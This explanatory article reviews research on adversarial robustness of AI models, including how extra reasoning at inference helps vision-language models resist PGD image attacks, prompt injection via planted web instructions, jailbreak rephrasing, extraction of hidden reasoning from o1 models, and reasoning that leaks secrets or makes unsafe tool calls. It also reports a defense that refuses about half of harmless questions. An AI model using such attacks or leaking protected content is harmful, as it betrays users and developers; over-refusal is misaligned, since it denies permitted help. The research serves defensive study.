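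If this is right, more robust networks should have regions with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues found that pattern across 18 networks, including Bartoldson's. The most robust networks had regions of about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs on the same measure. By this account, making networks robust requires bringing their number of dimensions much closer to the human one.

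Salvatore and colleagues also write that the changes that fool networks do not fool people. The Livermore judges contradict this for the 727 invalid images, but it fairly describes many of the others. Both explanations can therefore be true. Invalid images would limit the best possible score, and the oversized regions would keep networks well below it.

The geometric evidence is only a correlation, and the 90% confidence threshold makes it harder to interpret. Robust networks typically assign only 60% to 70% confidence even to test images they classify correctly. Their regions may look small partly because these networks rarely reach 90% confidence. A more direct test would be to train a network specifically to shrink the regions and see whether it resists attacks better.

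## Spending compute at inference to resist attacks

Adversarial training spends compute before anyone uses the model, and Bartoldson's 2024 scaling law predicted that it could achieve at most about 90% on CIFAR-10. Developers can also spend compute at inference, when the trained model answers, by having a reasoning model write out more intermediate steps before its final answer. In January 2025, OpenAI researchers found that longer reasoning protected their models against many text attacks but did much less against altered images. *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, an October 2025 paper led by Bartoldson, tries to explain the difference.

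### Text attacks and image attacks

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. In one group of tests, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore a marked part of the prompt. The attacker controlled that part and tried to force a particular wrong answer, such as 42. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack's success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned longer. The same happened in most tests where the attacker planted instructions on a web page the model was reading. The models had no training on these attacks.

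Longer reasoning helped less when the rule was vague. An attacker seeking harmful information could often rephrase the request until answering it no longer clearly broke the rules. Forty people who tried to make o1-preview violate its content policies needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest.

The OpenAI team tested image attacks on a version of o1 with vision, using Attack-Bard, a dataset of 200 photographs that researchers had altered, within a perturbation budget of 16/255, to fool Google's Bard chatbot. Such images often fool other models too, so the attacker needs no access to the model under attack. McDonald and colleagues report that the images fooled o1 46% of the time, and 39% of the time at the highest reasoning effort shown. Zaremba and colleagues count this as an improvement, but longer reasoning also raised accuracy on the unaltered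 photographs, so part of the gain may reflect better classification.

### The Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis

Bartoldson's explanation, the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), is that extra inference compute helps more when a model's training data better reflects the components of the attacked input.

Defenses that spend compute at inference depend on an instruction that the model should follow despite the attacker. The instruction may be explicit, such as an order to ignore certain text, or something the model learned in training, such as the idea that faint noise doesn't change what a photograph shows. Extra reasoning gives the model more opportunity to apply the instruction, but only if the model can still make sense of the input. An attack on an image's pixels can corrupt the model's internal representation of the image so badly that all later reasoning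 starts from a false premise.

McDonald and colleagues illustrate this with an attacked photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. Several vision language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text, described the photograph. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from Anthropic, then chose a label using only the description. A VLM without adversarial training described the photograph as an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" whether it reasoned a little or a lot. The most robust VLM described a black bird, possibly a duck. Given that description, Claude answered "redshank" with little reasoning and "American coot" with more. Across the whole dataset, more reasoning also did not improve Claude's accuracy when the descriptions came from the VLM without adversarial training.

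An adversarially trained vision-language model is trained on attacked images and on following instructions, but not on following instructions to resist an attack. The team suggests that the model can combine these skills, an ability called compositional generalization. If so, inference compute should have a "rich-get-richer" effect, adding the most robustness to models that already have some.

### Repeating a defensive instruction

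The main experiments compare three versions of LLaVA-v1.5, an open VLM. The standard version had no adversarial training. FARE-LLaVA's image encoder, which converts pixels into a form the language model can use, was briefly finetuned adversarially at a budget of 2/255. Delta2LLaVA, introduced in a paper Bartoldson and Kailkhura co-authored, had adversarial training at 8/255, both while its encoder learned from web images and while the whole model learned to answer questions about pictures. Under attack at 4/255, the three models averaged 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5 on four captioning and question-answering benchmarks.

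None of the three models was trained in long reasoning, so the team first added compute by lengthening the prompt. The model had to name the color, shape or texture of an object in a photograph while a PGD attack, with full access to the model, changed the photograph to force a wrong answer. The team added a defensive instruction to the prompt, to believe the text if the image contradicted it, followed by a short description of the object, given up to five times. They counted the PGD steps the attack needed, up to 100, and averaged the counts over three properties of four objects.

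| Model | Budget | No instruction | Description once | Description five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| Delta2LLaVA | 16/255 | Attack failed | Attack failed | Attack failed |
| LLaVA | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2LLaVA | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

At an attack budget of 64/255, the attack on the most robust model took 2.5 times as many steps with the full instruction, while the attack on the least robust took 1.2 times as many. Different starting points therefore do not fully explain the gap. FARE-LLaVA gained only 2.5 steps at this budget but 8.4 at 16/255, where the attacked images were closer to those in its training. The smaller budget is a useful control because it changes how familiar the attacked images are without changing the model.

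Some of these differences are uncertain. FARE-LLaVA's averages at 16/255 have standard errors of about 7 steps, nearly as large as the gain. When the team repeated the experiment with a slightly different prompt, FARE-LLaVA again gained at 16/255, from 17.8 steps to 31.3, but at 64/255 it gained less than standard LLaVA (0.9 steps against 3.3). Delta2LLaVA clearly differs from the other two models, but the order of those two is less clear.

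The results are also better evidence that the instruction helps than that extra compute does. About two-thirds of Delta2LLaVA's gain came from including the instruction and description once, and four more copies of the description added the rest. The description can also contain the answer. In the color test it states the object's true color, so a model that followed the instruction perfectly could ignore the photograph. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of whether a model can still follow text while under attack, but a real defender would rarely have a correct description to supply.

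A slower attack can still succeed, since an attacker can usually run more than 63 steps. A budget of 64/255 also lets each pixel value change by a quarter of its full range. Within that budget, successful attacks on Delta2LLaVA made a ball look visibly like a cube, and the resemblance was stronger when the prompt contained the defensive instruction. As with the invalid images in Bartoldson's 2024 study, the "wrong" answer may be a fair description of the altered picture.

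To check whether any extra text would help, the team replaced the descriptions with random text in one of the tests, which asked about the shape of a red ball. The attack on Delta2LLaVA at 64/255 went from 15.5 steps to 37.5 with two random passages, but only to 27.5 with five. Random text helped less than real descriptions, and less consistently, but the result suggests that some of the gain comes from having a longer prompt.

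Another experiment used photographs with hostile text written on them, which PGD altered further to make the model repeat that text. The team measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce the target text. After 300 steps, a defensive instruction raised the loss from 12.4 to 21.1 for Delta2LLaVA and from 7.0 to 7.2 for FARE-LLaVA, while the attack succeeded against standard LLaVA. But the instruction helped only when the team began the model's answer with a correct description. Without that opening it had little effect, even on Delta2LLaVA, and an opening of random text did not restore the benefit. McDonald and colleagues argue that the correct opening lets the model satisfy the instruction by stopping there. That fits the hypothesis, but the condition is narrow and each setting had only two runs.

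### Step-by-step reasoning on attacked photographs

The team then returned to Attack-Bard, the dataset on which o1 had struggled, and replaced the repeated text with chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each model chose from 30 labels for every image, first directly and then after describing the image in up to 500 tokens (short pieces of text). The table gives accuracy in percent.

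| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, direct | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Delta2LLaVA | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 |

McDonald and colleagues report a benefit on attacked images only for the two robust models, because they used a significance threshold of 0.01. Standard LLaVA's gain had a p-value of 0.042, which would be significant at the more common threshold of 0.05. Even at the stricter threshold, a significant gain in one model and a non-significant gain in another do not show that the gains differ. Delta2LLaVA gained 11 points and standard LLaVA 6.5, a difference of nine photographs out of 200.

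Whether the more robust model benefits more from reasoning also depends on how the benefit is measured. Reasoning multiplied each model's accuracy on attacked images by almost the same factor, about 1.17, but it eliminated 29% of Delta2LLaVA's errors and only 10% of standard LLaVA's.

A comparison within each model is more persuasive. Standard LLaVA gained 12.5 points from reasoning on clean photographs but only about half as much on attacked ones, while the robust models gained nearly the same amount on both. This comparison accounts for the possibility that some models are better at reasoning, but the three models still differ in more than robustness. For example, Delta2LLaVA's encoder was pretrained separately on web images.

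Model size could be another explanation, so the team also tested Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, two much larger VLMs. Reasoning improved their accuracy by 5 and 10.5 points on clean photographs, but by only 0.5 and 5 points on attacked ones. Size alone therefore did not produce the full benefit. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* similarly reports that larger text models without explicit safety training were not consistently more robust. However, the two large VLMs chose among 1,000 labels instead of 30, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of the LLaVA models.

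### Making a reasoning model more robust

In the cleanest test, Bartoldson changed the robustness of a single model. He adversarially finetuned the image encoder of InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, an open vision-language model trained to reason. On Attack-Bard, the original model gained little from longer reasoning, while the finetuned one gained substantially. The team fixed the reasoning length and averaged 30 evaluations per setting, because results on 200 images vary a lot from run to run.

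One photograph shows a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. In 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the finetuned model mentioned the snout 28 times and answered correctly. The original mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent and answered incorrectly. However, written reasoning can be a poor guide to how a model reached its answer. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) tested models with misleading captions or a false first line of reasoning. The accuracy of open models dropped substantially, and even when they answered correctly, their written reasoning often contradicted the answer. Closed models were considerably more robust.

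Results in the appendix of *Get RICH or Die Scaling* complicate the rich-get-richer idea, because more initial robustness did not always lead to a larger gain from longer reasoning. The team made several robust versions of InternVL with different training budgets. Those trained with smaller budgets were more accurate on attacked images with almost no time to reason, but a version trained at 4/255 gained relatively little from reasoning longer. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already provided most of the improvement that reasoning could have brought. The small-budget versions had also lost accuracy on clean images, whereas every setting that preserved clean accuracy benefited from longer reasoning. The training's effect on a model's other abilities therefore also seems to matter.

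McDonald and colleagues advise developers to combine defenses at training and at inference. They do not think every model needs full adversarial training. Light finetuning of the encoder was enough for InternVL, and they expect models made robust in other ways to benefit too, though they have not tested this. They leave the largest commercial models to future work. Because the study measures inference compute in tokens and repetitions instead of FLOPs, it cannot show how to divide a fixed budget between training and inference.

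### When longer reasoning adds risk

Longer reasoning also produces more text that an attacker might exploit. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, varying the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Judging only the final answers, they found results similar to OpenAI's. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of planted instructions at the lowest limit and 75% at the highest. It kept a secret in its prompt about 60% of the time at the lowest limit and 80% at the highest. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

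The trend reversed when the team judged the reasoning itself. For a model called R1-Qwen-14B, the share of cases in which the reasoning stayed free of the planted instruction fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose. Secrets leaked into the reasoning more often too, and so did harmful content. A simple calculation explains why. If every token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, the probability of a leak somewhere in L tokens is

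$$\Pr[\text{leak}] \ge 1-(1-p)^{L}$$

With p at one in 10,000, that is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues point out that someone planting instructions usually cares only about the model's final output, while someone after a password can read it in the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning helps, but contestants in a red-teaming competition extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Hiding it also doesn't prevent a model from making unsafe calls to outside software while it reasons. In a simulation, the share of cases in which Phi-4-reason avoided such calls fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning grew longer. The models in that test had no real tools, so the figure only roughly indicates the danger.

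McDonald and colleagues reply that their method achieves large gains with relatively little extra compute, which limits the exposure. They add that some of the gains came from lengthening the prompt instead of the model's output. Lengthening the prompt does avoid the problem, but they did this only in the experiments with repeated text. Their Attack-Bard results depend on reasoning that the model writes. Those results still stand, because the test images, such as a photograph of a weevil, contain no secrets to leak. The objection would matter much more for a language model that holds sensitive weapons information, the case Bartoldson raised with Livermore's newsroom.

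### Checking requests with several models

Developers can also use inference compute for separate safety checks. *AegisLLM*, by Cai, Shabihi and colleagues, divides the work among four language-model agents: one decides whether a request is safe, another answers it, a third checks the answer and the last writes refusals. Bartoldson is fifth of the eight authors, six of whom are at the University of Maryland. The system improves the agents' instructions automatically from a small set of examples, without retraining the models. On a benchmark of attempts to get around safety rules, where lower scores are better, it cut the score of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, from 0.078 to 0.038. It still fully answered 88.5% of harmless questions that merely looked suspicious. A leading defense that retrains the model scored 0.022 but refused about half of the harmless questions. On a multiple-choice test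 of hazardous knowledge, the system's accuracy in biology and cybersecurity fell to about 25%, the level of guessing. The underlying model still contains the knowledge, but the system picks an answer at random when it flags a question as unsafe.
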